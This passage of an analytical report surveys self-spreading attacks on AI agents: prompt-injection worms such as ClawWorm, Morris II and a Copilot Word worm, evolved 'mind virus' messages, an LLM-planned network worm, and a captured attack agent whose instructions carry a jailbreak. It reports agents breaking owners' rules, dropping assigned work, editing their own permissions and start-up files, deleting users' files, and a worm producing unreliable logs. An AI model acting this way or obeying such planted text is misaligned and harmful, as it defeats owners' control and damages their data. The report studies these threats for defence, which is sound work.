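The team also estimated how far ClawWorm might spread among 40,000 agents. In their model, the share of agents infected in the long run is

I = 1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + k·s)

where s is the worm's success rate, k is the number of other agents each one meets in a cycle of interaction, and γ is the share of infected agents that owners clean up per cycle. With Kimi-K2.5's success rate of 0.40, five contacts and 5% of infections cleaned up, about 95% of agents would end up infected. If owners cleaned up half of the infections in every cycle, the share would fall to 37%.

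The researchers assumed the figure of five contacts rather than measuring it. With one contact per cycle and half of the infections cleaned up, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the worm dies out. An agent that talks only to its owner has no such contacts. The success rates also come from a quiet channel with no human bystanders, and the researchers expect real conversations to slow the worm down. The projection therefore applies better to a densely connected network of agents than to OpenClaw's present users.

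### Which degree of control the worm achieved

ClawWorm clearly showed the first degree of losing control, in which an agent takes a hidden extra action. After a restart, the infected agents carried out the worm's action and kept answering ordinary messages.

The main trials can't show whether the worm could override an owner's instructions, because the owners had given none that conflicted with it. A test of defences comes closer to showing this. The researchers took safety rules that OpenClaw users had published and added them to the files of agents running on four of the models. Without these rules, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside text as data rather than instructions lowered it to 53%. Each condition had 180 trials, so the last two results differ by only about four trials.

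The strictest set of rules forbade agents to change their own files on instructions from a message, web page or skill. The worm still succeeded in 37% of trials, and in those trials the agents broke an explicit rule set by their owner, which is the second degree. In the failures, the researchers usually found the owner's rule and the worm's lines side by side in the same file. The model treated both as equally authoritative and followed the worm's lines, which were more concrete and came in numbered steps.

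The evidence is incomplete for the third degree, in which the owner's corrections don't last. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The worm's text was still in the file after the last restart in every trial, and the agents repeated its action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. No trial included an owner who noticed the problem and objected, so it is unknown whether an agent would have deleted the lines when told to, or stopped for a day and then started again.

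### Blocking commands and blocking changes

OpenClaw has settings that limit what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. The researchers first restricted the commands an agent could run. This stopped every payload, so the worm's success rate, as the study defined it, fell to zero. But agents still saved the worm's text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, almost as often as before, because OpenClaw edits files with a different tool from the one that runs commands. A payload that needed no commands would still have worked.

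Running the agent's tools in a sandbox was much more effective, and none of the three stages succeeded in any trial. The agent could still change files in the sandbox, but OpenClaw discarded the changes when the session ended, so the worm never reached the real standing instructions. The sandbox would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted, such as a note that totals should be in euros.

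Few people seem to use either control. The researchers found 36 backups and 14 active deployments among OpenClaw configurations published on GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on or commands restricted. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but the owners of 29 of the 36 backups had thought about security enough to require a login to reach the agent. A login doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined.

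The researchers want OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on by default. They also propose keeping chat messages in a separate, less trusted part of the context and reviewing skills before the marketplace offers them. *ZoneClaw* proposes dividing the saved memory into zones as well. Write-protecting the settings files would be another way to keep the worm's text out of them.

A scanner alone is weaker protection. Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, checks new skills for suspicious patterns and blocked all the original payloads. The researchers rewrote them, and the new versions passed the scanner and completed the cycle in 57% of 60 trials. On OpenClaw, attacks through skills had succeeded against the same model in 91% of trials.

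### Agents that wake up on a schedule

ClawWorm doesn't act until the agent restarts. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, attacked agents that also wake up at set intervals to work through a saved list of pending tasks. If a worm gets into that list, the agent will act on it at the next interval, even if its owner is asleep. How fast the worm spreads then depends mainly on the length of the interval.

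Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for saved files whose text can reach the model. It found 31 such files in three open-source agents, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Starting from a single message, their worm spread through a chain of three agents without human help, both within each of the three systems and from one system to another. The study's main contribution is showing that a worm can cross between systems unchanged, since ClawWorm had to be modified to work on Hermes.

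The results are hard to compare with ClawWorm's because Zha and Wang mostly report whether an attack worked, not how often. They give a success rate only for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small, older models. The rate was 100% on both, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

Zha and Wang also found that agents followed planted text more readily when it arrived in the user's role than in the system prompt, even though developers train models to give the system prompt priority. They suggest that models treat the user's text as a direct order and the system prompt as background, and that text near the end of the context carries more weight. They report the two rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the effect is unclear.

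Their proposed defence starts from the order of events in an infection:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

In this attack, an agent writes untrusted text to a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky, such as messaging another agent. No single step is unusual, so separate permissions for each step can't identify the attack. Zha and Wang's system instead tracks which files contain untrusted text and stops the model from reading them while the agent is allowed to take risky actions. If the model has to read something from outside, such as an incoming message, the system blocks risky actions afterwards.

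Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the cycle under these rules. The proof assumes that the system detects every relevant read and marks as untrusted everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text. These assumptions are demanding, and the rules could also interfere with legitimate work. For example, a supplier's invoice is untrusted text and sending email is on the list of risky actions, so after reading the invoice, the small firm's agent couldn't email the total unless something outside the model had cleared it. Zha and Wang say that the defence didn't disrupt legitimate tasks, but they tested it on only one of the three systems and give no figures.

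### Text that survives outside the agent

A clean settings file doesn't protect an agent for long if the hostile text remains in emails or documents that the agent will read again. Morris II, the first worm of this kind, spread through email in 2024. It is named after the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet. IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진* credits Morris II to researchers at Cornell Tech, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit.

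Morris II targeted assistants that look up old emails when they write new ones. A hostile email sat in the mailbox until the assistant retrieved it. The model then copied the hostile text into its reply, along with private details from other messages, and the recipient's assistant stored the reply. The researchers hid instructions in both text and images, and tested the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, an open-source model. They didn't try it on any public email assistant. Morris II introduced the idea of a prompt that makes a model reproduce the prompt itself, but the attack didn't change the assistant's standing instructions.

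*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) combines the two kinds of storage. In its simulations, each person has a private assistant, and the assistants can't contact one another. An assistant reads a document containing hidden instructions and saves the instructions in its memory. When its owner later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant inserts the instructions there too. The owner sends that document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it. Because people unknowingly spread the instructions by sharing documents, turning off messages between agents would not help.

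The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one infected document at the start. The attacker's goal ended up in the memory of 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38% of those running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The chain of infection reached a fourth assistant in 76% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 24% with Luna. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three infected documents, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running Luna.

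These figures depend on a web service run by the attacker. The hidden instructions told each assistant to send every new document to the service, which inserted a clean copy of the instructions and returned the document. The researchers argue that the assistant still does the copying, because it drafts the instructions before it contacts the service. But without the service, assistants summarised and paraphrased the instructions, which degraded with every hop. A company that limits which sites its agents can contact would therefore weaken the attack considerably.

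Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent the service some of their owners' documents, which is a hidden extra action of the first degree. The attacker's main goals ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. The results show how many assistants remembered these goals, not how many carried them out.

The study suggests another reason an owner's correction might not last. After an owner wipes an assistant's memory, the assistant could read another infected document the next day. In one of the larger simulations, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 of the 60 time steps. The researchers infer that wiping memories would not end an outbreak, though they didn't test this in their experiments.

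The attack cost more to develop against stronger models. An AI agent under human supervision searched for wording that worked on each model, and it needed 4,002 test jobs to succeed against Luna. The researchers stopped the search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of attacks were reaching a second assistant. Luna had looked similar at that stage, so the researchers don't take the result as evidence that Grok is immune.

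They also tried checking memories before the assistant saved them. An existing classifier that looks for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that were worded like instructions. An attacker who knew about the classifier might be able to evade it by rewording the text.

### Agents that change their own permissions

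Some settings files set which actions an agent may take without asking. An agent that can edit such a file can remove its own restrictions, and the change lasts into the next session.

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated AgentHopper, a virus that used weaknesses of this kind to spread between coding agents from different companies through shared code projects. When a programmer's agent read an infected project, hidden text made it run a program that infected the programmer's other projects. The virus could then spread to colleagues who worked on those projects. Several of the agents could edit their own settings without permission. GitHub Copilot could turn off its own requests for confirmation after reading some text, whereas in the attack on Amazon's extension, the attacker's code turned them off. The companies had fixed the flaws by the time Rehberger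 published the demonstration.

A related flaw turned up the following year in Kiro, an Amazon code editor with a built-in agent. AWS's notice *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on 2 June, explains that an attacker's text could make the agent write to files that the editor runs automatically when somebody opens a folder. Miasma exploited the same kind of automatic start in Visual Studio Code. Kiro's agent doesn't change its permissions but gets around them, because the editor runs the attacker's commands without any further decision by the model.

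AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and credits the security company Cymulate with helping to resolve it. There is no workaround for earlier versions, so their users have to update. The notice doesn't mention any attacks that used the flaw.

### Worms of this kind outside the laboratory

By the end of September 2026, no one had confirmed a real outbreak of a worm that spreads by getting AI agents to copy its text. The closest case is a demonstration on a commercially available product.

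Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy that text into new documents. The text was in tiny white letters, which Copilot reads like any others, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In his test, the worm also halved the financial figures in a report. The new document could infect others even after the original was gone, and Copilot could find an infected file on its own while searching the user's online storage.

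Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026. A change in April blocked his original wording, but a new wording worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, and by the next day he had bypassed that too. According to *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026), he published his findings after 144 days without a complete fix but withheld the exact text. Unlike ClawWorm, this worm doesn't change the assistant's settings and exists only in documents. But Måløy had also found that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, which persisted across sessions until somebody deleted it. Microsoft has fixed that flaw.

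During security testing, an internal OpenAI system for attacking the company's own models produced prompt injections that agents copied into their emails and files, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). The company saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such injections.

Attackers are addressing agents directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show whether any agent obeyed the injections or passed them on.

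## An experiment on instructions that evolve and spread between agents

In the ClawWorm and Morris II studies, researchers chose an attack and observed how far it spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write many versions of a message, kept the ones that spread best, and repeated the process. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Swiss university EPFL, published the study in August. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. It spreads by persuasion in ordinary messages, so the wording of those messages changes rather than any program code.

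### Breeding a message

The researchers started with a pool of candidate messages. They gave each message to one agent, let that agent talk to others, and scored the message by how fully the others took up its idea. They kept the high scorers, had the open-weight language model Kimi K2.5 write new variants of them, and tested the variants in the same way. Kimi could see the scores and, in the second of the study's two experiments, the conversations too, so its changes were informed guesses, unlike the random mutations of biology. The researchers chose Kimi because Claude models refused to write such messages.

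A pool like this tends to fill up with near-copies of one success. In the second experiment the researchers always kept the best candidate, but ranked the rest by

adjusted score = ½ × spread + ½ × difference

Spread and difference both range from 0 to 1, and difference measures how little a candidate message's wording overlaps with that of the messages already chosen. A message with 0.9 for spread and 0.1 for difference scores 0.5, so it ranks below one with 0.6 for both.

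Each candidate's score came from the best of its three runs, so a mediocre message could earn a perfect score by luck. The team retested the winners over longer runs before using them.

The evolved messages shared an odd style, with many references to consciousness, persistence and protocols. Selection doesn't seem to be the main cause, since themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the successful messages but also in 96% of those that Kimi wrote from the same prompt without selection. When the researchers removed these themes, the harmful ideologies usually spread less well, while most messages that demanded a specific action spread about as well as before. A scanner that looked for the style would therefore miss some messages that work.

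### One infected member in a team of six

In the first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks, and each ran for 30 turns. The researchers infected one agent by putting the message in its system prompt. That agent could only write to its teammates, so at first the idea could spread only through conversation. The other five could also run code, change files and keep a private memory file.

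Shortly before the end, each of the five agents was told that its context was about to disappear and that it had one more turn to save whatever mattered to it. A language model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For an idea about protecting whales, an agent that only retold a story it had heard scored 1, and to score 3 it had to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing ways to help whales.

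This test is strict, but the agents' opening instructions told them to record ideas from teammates in the memory file, which may have encouraged them to write about the message. The test also counts an agent as clean if it acts on the idea but records nothing. The researchers had tried judging the conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods unreliable.

The experiment tested two mostly harmless ideas, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of a single country (averaged over versions for America, China and Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted AI supremacy, while those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The mostly harmless ideas spread much more widely, although DeepSeek's agents failed to write anything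 about AI welfare in their memory files, apparently because they lacked the skill.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at resisting harmful ideas, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the harmful messages had evolved on Gemini 3 Flash, not on the other models tested. Haiku's resistance, at least, looks real, because the team had first tried to evolve harmful messages against it and failed every time.

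The spread also depended on how the agents were connected. In the arrangement described so far, the infected agent could write to all five teammates. In the other, it could write to only one, who could reach the rest. Few agents took up the ideas in that second arrangement because the spread usually stopped after the first teammate, though in some trials the ideas reached the others. The messages had evolved in the fully connected team, where one persistent agent could do most of the persuading, so a message could succeed there without making its readers good at spreading it.

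### Agents that dropped their assigned work

In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, the infected agent wrote to its teammates that their assigned tasks were a distraction from the cause of AI supremacy. The teammates agreed and dropped their tasks to work on the new cause. They wrote manifestos, a script that copied the text into other files, and a change to a start-up file that would make the text reappear in later sessions. One noted in its memory that it had altered the team's statistics program. The agents also tried to query the cloud service for information about the machine they were running on.

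None of this caused harm outside the sandbox, and agents made the network query in only one of 20 trials. Changes to start-up files and scripts for spreading the text were much more common. Agents also often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, and some of these conversations were between two agents that had both started out clean.

This is the second degree of losing control. The system prompt and the task queue contained the owner's wishes, but the agents followed competing instructions from a teammate with no authority over anyone. The trial can't show whether an owner could have regained control of them, because no owner stepped in.

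A harmless idea can also waste an owner's money. In a run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that were supposed to build small programming tools planned a project to translate whale calls and wrote code for it. They also planned to contact whale researchers but had no email access.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested whether a message could survive without its original sender. An agent carrying the message met a clean agent, each in its own sandbox, and each had ten turns to talk. The researchers then wiped both agents' contexts. If the second agent had taken up the message, it went on to meet another clean agent, with only its saved files to draw on. Each such meeting is called a hop. The researchers ran a batch of meetings at every hop, often 20, and used the share that ended in infection as the chance of transmission.

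Every agent had a memory file and a personality file modelled on OpenClaw's, and the personality file normally held OpenClaw's default text.

Messages from the coding team adapted badly to the chain. Those promoting AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first newcomer. Three others lasted ten hops, but their ideology faded on the way. New messages were then evolved in the chain itself, and some of those kept their ideology mostly intact. Many still drifted, because each agent retold the idea in its own words and mixed it with its default personality. One message about American dominance turned into a remark about the processor and operating system that the agents ran on. Agents kept infecting each other at the same rate after the original idea was lost.

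Through selection, the messages evolved to overcome this problem by including a demand that agents copy the text word for word. The researchers compare such messages to a quine, a program whose output is its own source code.

They also evolved four messages, each containing a different instruction: save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a programmer's files, run an installation script from an unknown source, and delete the files in a user's home directory. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The deletion message worked by presenting the user's documents as rubbish that somebody else had left on a shared machine. A fifth message, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

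The table shows how much the results for these action messages depended on where an agent had saved the message. One row adds up to 99% because of rounding.

| Where the infected agent kept the message | Share of cases | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

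An agent that stored the message outside its personality file, and so outside its system prompt, often overlooked or dismissed the message the next time it started.

With these messages, too, more capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the agent that started with the message in its own personality file deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, though less so when its personality file was blank. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Haiku.

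Messages could improve even without Kimi. The team ran the four action messages for 20 hops, and agents sometimes edited the text before saving it, though nobody had asked them to improve it. Some edited versions of the advertisement and the installation message infected new agents more often than the originals did. One successful edit named an agent who had supposedly introduced the procedure, which made the procedure look more legitimate. The test was artificial because the researchers wiped every file except the personality file to make exact comparison easier.

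### When each infection leads to more than one

Whether a message spreads through a large population depends on how many agents each infected agent infects in turn. Suppose an infected agent contacts five clean agents and has a 40% chance of infecting each. On average it infects

R = 5 × 0.4 = 2

If each of those two also contacts five clean agents, the expected number of new infections goes 2, 4, 8, 16. If each contact has only a 10% chance of causing infection, R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the expected numbers go 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. Most infected agents then infect nobody (the chance of failing with all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%), and the spread tends to die out, after one new infection on average. The spread can also die out by chance when R is above one. At R = 2, early failures to infect end it about 11% of the time.

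Papadopoulos and colleagues also express this rule in terms of meetings. If the chance of infection is p, an infected agent has to meet more than 1/p others for the infection to keep spreading. Combining the two rows of the table gives a p of about 0.5 in the chain, so just over two meetings each would be enough, as long as the agents were as idle and as ready to talk as those in the experiment.

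The rule assumes a steady supply of clean agents, which a team of six doesn't have. Suppose the first agent has a 40% chance of infecting each of its five teammates, and infects two. If both newly infected agents then contact the remaining three, each of the three has a 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 chance of infection. That gives an average of 1.92 new infections, or 0.96 for each agent spreading the message. R has fallen below one in a single step, although the message is just as persuasive and nearly four of the five teammates now carry it.

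A low R can also understate the risk in a small team. If each teammate has a 10% chance of taking up the message, the spread would die out in a large population, but the chance that at least one of five teammates takes it up is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the whole team shares a machine, an attacker may need only one. The first agent in the coding trial could write to the same teammates repeatedly over 30 turns, so its success there is weak evidence of what one short contact would achieve.

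### A paragraph that stopped the spread

The most effective defence in the study was a paragraph at the end of the personality file. It described mind viruses and told the agent to refuse if anyone asked it to do something and pass the request on. The researchers used the first draft of this paragraph. With it in place, none of the four action messages spread along the chain, and the clean agent often persuaded the infected one to delete the message.

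Those messages had evolved against agents that had no warning. The team repeated the selection process against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had one, and gave Kimi the conversations to show what the messages had to get around. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, no message had spread beyond the first newcomer. The most successful, a version of the advertisement with a much subtler request to pass it on, infected that newcomer about 5% of the time. By the 1/p rule, it would have needed more than 20 meetings per agent to keep spreading, and even that estimate is generous because the message never made a second hop.

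The researchers' explanation is that the message's only essential part is the request to pass it on. When they or Kimi toned that request down, agents stopped spreading the message. The warning targets that request, much like Gen Digital's advice to concentrate on a loader's handover.

That is good evidence that the warning works against this kind of message on this model. But the second round of selection covered only action messages in the chain, so it's unclear how well the warning would protect a coding team from an ideology. Kimi may also have been a weak attacker. It had failed to find a deletion message that spread on Haiku, and the one the researchers used came from Claude Code, which tested and revised its own drafts after they had talked it out of refusing. They don't report testing the warning against new messages from Claude Code. They also didn't try a jailbreak designed to make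 an agent ignore its system prompt, which they accept might work. ClawWorm often got past an explicit written rule, so a good result for one paragraph doesn't show that written rules work in general.

Influence may spread between agents without any request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by giving it words with no apparent connection to that concept. The bias then spread through a network of six agents, growing weaker but not disappearing. A slight bias towards a concept is much less harmful than deleting somebody's files, but an agent watching for requests to pass something on might find nothing suspicious in such a conversation.

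The study doesn't measure whether the warning makes agents reject harmless requests, either. People often ask colleagues to do something and tell the others, and an agent that treated every such request as an infection would be hard to work with.

### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Evolving a message for a particular purpose takes a lot of work, may fail, and may produce something that works on only one model. Attackers also often have an easier option. In a coding team like the one they tested, controlling one agent already gives access to the shared machine, and on a social network, flooding the site with automated posts is simpler.

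Their search for real cases supports this. They examined about 1.4 million posts, dating up to 18 March 2026, from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. After removing a spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found roughly 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that tried to start something like a mind virus. In the clearest example, most of the activity came from seven accounts that posted in sync. A few other agents did what the posts asked, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer without its main promoter, though people who had read about it may have kept it going. The search used keywords for explicit requests, so it could have missed subtler attempts.

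The team also built a private imitation of Moltbook and evolved posts for it. None of the posts went on to infect a second agent, even when the request was harmless. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts diluted whatever the agents passed on. The researchers had some success only with an installation script that overwrote the agent's personality file, in which case ordinary code did the copying.

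Most agents in the chain had no work to do, an editable personality file and one other agent to talk to, all of which helped the messages spread. Infection rates fell when the researchers gave the agents tasks, mainly because infected agents turned to the tasks and failed to pass the messages on. But the selection process was basic, used few runs and left out known jailbreaks, so a determined attacker might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the finding that its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, though the study also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted a user's documents and keys.

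The conclusion that the risk is limited is more convincing for public networks than for companies that give each agent a narrow job. In such a company, an outsider might be able to reach only the agent that answers customers' emails. If the agent that can make payments is several hops away, a message that spreads by itself could be the only way to reach it. Cleaning up would also be harder than in the experiments. The company would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any it missed could infect the others again.

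## Attack programs that use a language model to choose their next step

Some attack programs give a language model the result of each step and let it choose the next one. PROMPTFLUX, by contrast, was designed to rewrite its code but kept the same plan in every version. In 2026 a research group in Toronto built a worm that uses a language model to choose its steps, and measured its spread in a closed laboratory. That summer, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an attack agent in use on the open internet, but did not see what the agent achieved.

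### A worm that plans each break-in

Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and installing the patch blocked that route. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a worm could instead work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. The work comes from Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto, with colleagues at Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow.

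The worm combines a harness with an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers have not named. They did not train the model further, and it fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their requests to the machines running the model. The worm doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company can block its access to the model.

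The test network imitated a company network, with 33 virtual machines standing in for servers, workstations and small connected devices. Some ran Linux and others ran Windows. The researchers gave every machine at least one known type of weakness, such as an old unpatched flaw or a default password. In each of 15 trials, they released a single copy of the worm with no information about the machines and let it run for seven days.

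Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. The researchers had put the controls that contained it outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't change them. They couldn't trust the worm's logs, so they used separate programs to check which machines it had actually taken over.

### Changing the plan after a failure

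A small model tends to repeat an approach that has already failed. To prevent this, the harness divides each step into several requests to the model. One request produces a plan, another checks the plan against a record of past attempts and removes anything that has already failed, and a third chooses an action. The model then summarises the result and classifies whether the attack is making progress. After several negative results in a row from this check, the harness makes the model switch to a different theory about the machine's weakness. Once the worm has used its allotted steps, it moves on to another machine, and the same copy or a different one can retry the first machine later.

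The small firm's invoice agent could use the same method for a harmless task. Suppose it can't find any text in an invoice. Its first explanation is that the file is damaged, so it downloads the file again, but the new copy has no text either. With that failure on record, the agent doesn't try a third download. Its next explanation is that the invoice is a scanned picture, so it runs a text-recognition tool and finds the total. A model can suggest explanations that nobody wrote into the program, whereas a conventional program could handle this invoice only if its programmer had thought of scanned invoices.

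Much of the worm's adaptability comes from ordinary code in the harness. The model generates theories, but a counter forces it to drop them. The harness also supplies advice suited to each situation and looks up documented weaknesses. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models because they gave the models too little support of this kind.

### How far the worm spread

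On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. In two of the 15 runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies. The preprint gives the exploited share of the network as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, not by the 33 machines.

Single attempts were much less reliable, and only 44% of them gained full control. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a misplaced quotation mark. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, the probability that at least one of three succeeded would be

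1 − (1 − 0.44)³ ≈ 0.82

and a few more attempts would take over almost any machine. In fact, about ten machines were still holding out after a week. Some were evidently much harder for this model than others, and the spread slowed when mainly those were left.

The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, the worm could look up a document with public instructions for exploiting them. This shows that a small model can use new instructions, which leaves companies less time to install patches. The test doesn't show whether the model could discover such flaws itself.

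The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry, which used the same prewritten exploit on every machine, hit hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

To run several week-long trials at once, the researchers also had every copy of the worm use a shared pool of GPUs instead of the GPUs on infected machines that it was designed to use. In a separate test, the worm installed the model and a copy of itself on a machine with its own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that the worm can spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could keep running for a week using only the GPUs on infected machines.

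A similar test by Palisade Research suggests rapid progress. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into an easy, undefended server and set up a working copy of another company's open-weight model in 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

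### How much alarm the result justifies

Guan and colleagues conclude that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". David Lie, a professor at Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). Lie is not a co-author, but Guan and colleagues thank him in the preprint for his feedback, so he is not a complete outsider. He also pointed out that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses.

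Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts saw a reason to panic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the narrower point that the experiment is stronger evidence of adaptation than of an ability to operate unnoticed.

The conditions of the test support that reading. Every machine had a weakness, none ran security software, and each could connect directly to all the others. In a real company the worm would have to search among well-protected machines, and a single failed attempt might raise an alarm. The researchers also left out concealment on purpose, to avoid making the worm more dangerous than they needed. They warn that an attacker could direct the model to evade detection, but their results don't show how well a model of this size would do it.

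The result is still worth taking seriously. Weaknesses like those in the test are common in real companies, and most of the failures were mistakes in writing code or using tools, which newer models should make less often. However, outsiders will find the results hard to check because the researchers withheld the model's name and much of the harness from the preprint. They say they are working on a way to give vetted colleagues access.

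### An agent captured by a decoy

Symantec found the agent through a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that researchers can study them. The honeypot looked like an AI service that anyone on the internet could use without a password. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which Symantec described in a report on 21 October 2026.

According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the operators gave the model about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling infected machines. The agent was also meant to install cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a computer's processor to earn digital money for someone else. In a mode the operators named "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films,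 the model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

The instructions also contained a jailbreak. One part presented collecting passwords as routine programming. Another cast the model as a devoted companion who would betray the operator by refusing. The operators also banned words that often appear in refusals.

Unlike the Toronto worm, which carries its own model, this agent was built to use someone else's. Infosecurity Magazine explains that the model plans the attack while the tool's own modules do the scanning, the break-ins and the mining. In the loop that Li and colleagues describe, the attackers supply the context, the outside model turns it into tool calls, and the attackers carry them out.

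### What Symantec saw and what it did not

The decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted a model to do, but not whether any model did it or whether any attack succeeded. Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) stresses that 100,000 steps was a limit in the agent's design, not the number of steps it had taken. The Toronto worm needed an elaborate harness to keep a model from repeating its mistakes, and it's unclear how well this agent would have worked over even a few hundred steps.

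Some coverage blurred this distinction. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the thefts and the mining as things the agent had done. According to the body of the article, Symantec's report gives no number of attackers or victims.

A day after the instructions arrived, a different address sent the decoy another request, this time for the model to decode a script. The script would have installed a cryptocurrency miner, apparently on servers that handle video from cameras. The decoy saved the script without running it, so this too is evidence of intent.

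The decoy also recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for settings files. The figure shows how quickly an open AI service attracts attention, but it doesn't measure this one agent's activity.

Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reports an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig investigated. The attacker got in through a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running code, and a language-model agent ran the next stage. The stolen data included passwords for the victim's Amazon cloud account, which the attacker used to explore the account. The attack took less than an hour.

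In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers have adopted several other frameworks, and that such tools can change tactics according to how the target responds.

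### Running models at other people's expense

Using someone else's model without permission is known as LLMjacking. Sysdig says it coined the word in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. Thieves first used stolen cloud passwords to get free access to paid models, and later began selling that access. In June 2026, Sysdig described an attacker using an exposed model to power an automated attack tool. The company saw the attacker test the tool but did not see them use it on anyone else.

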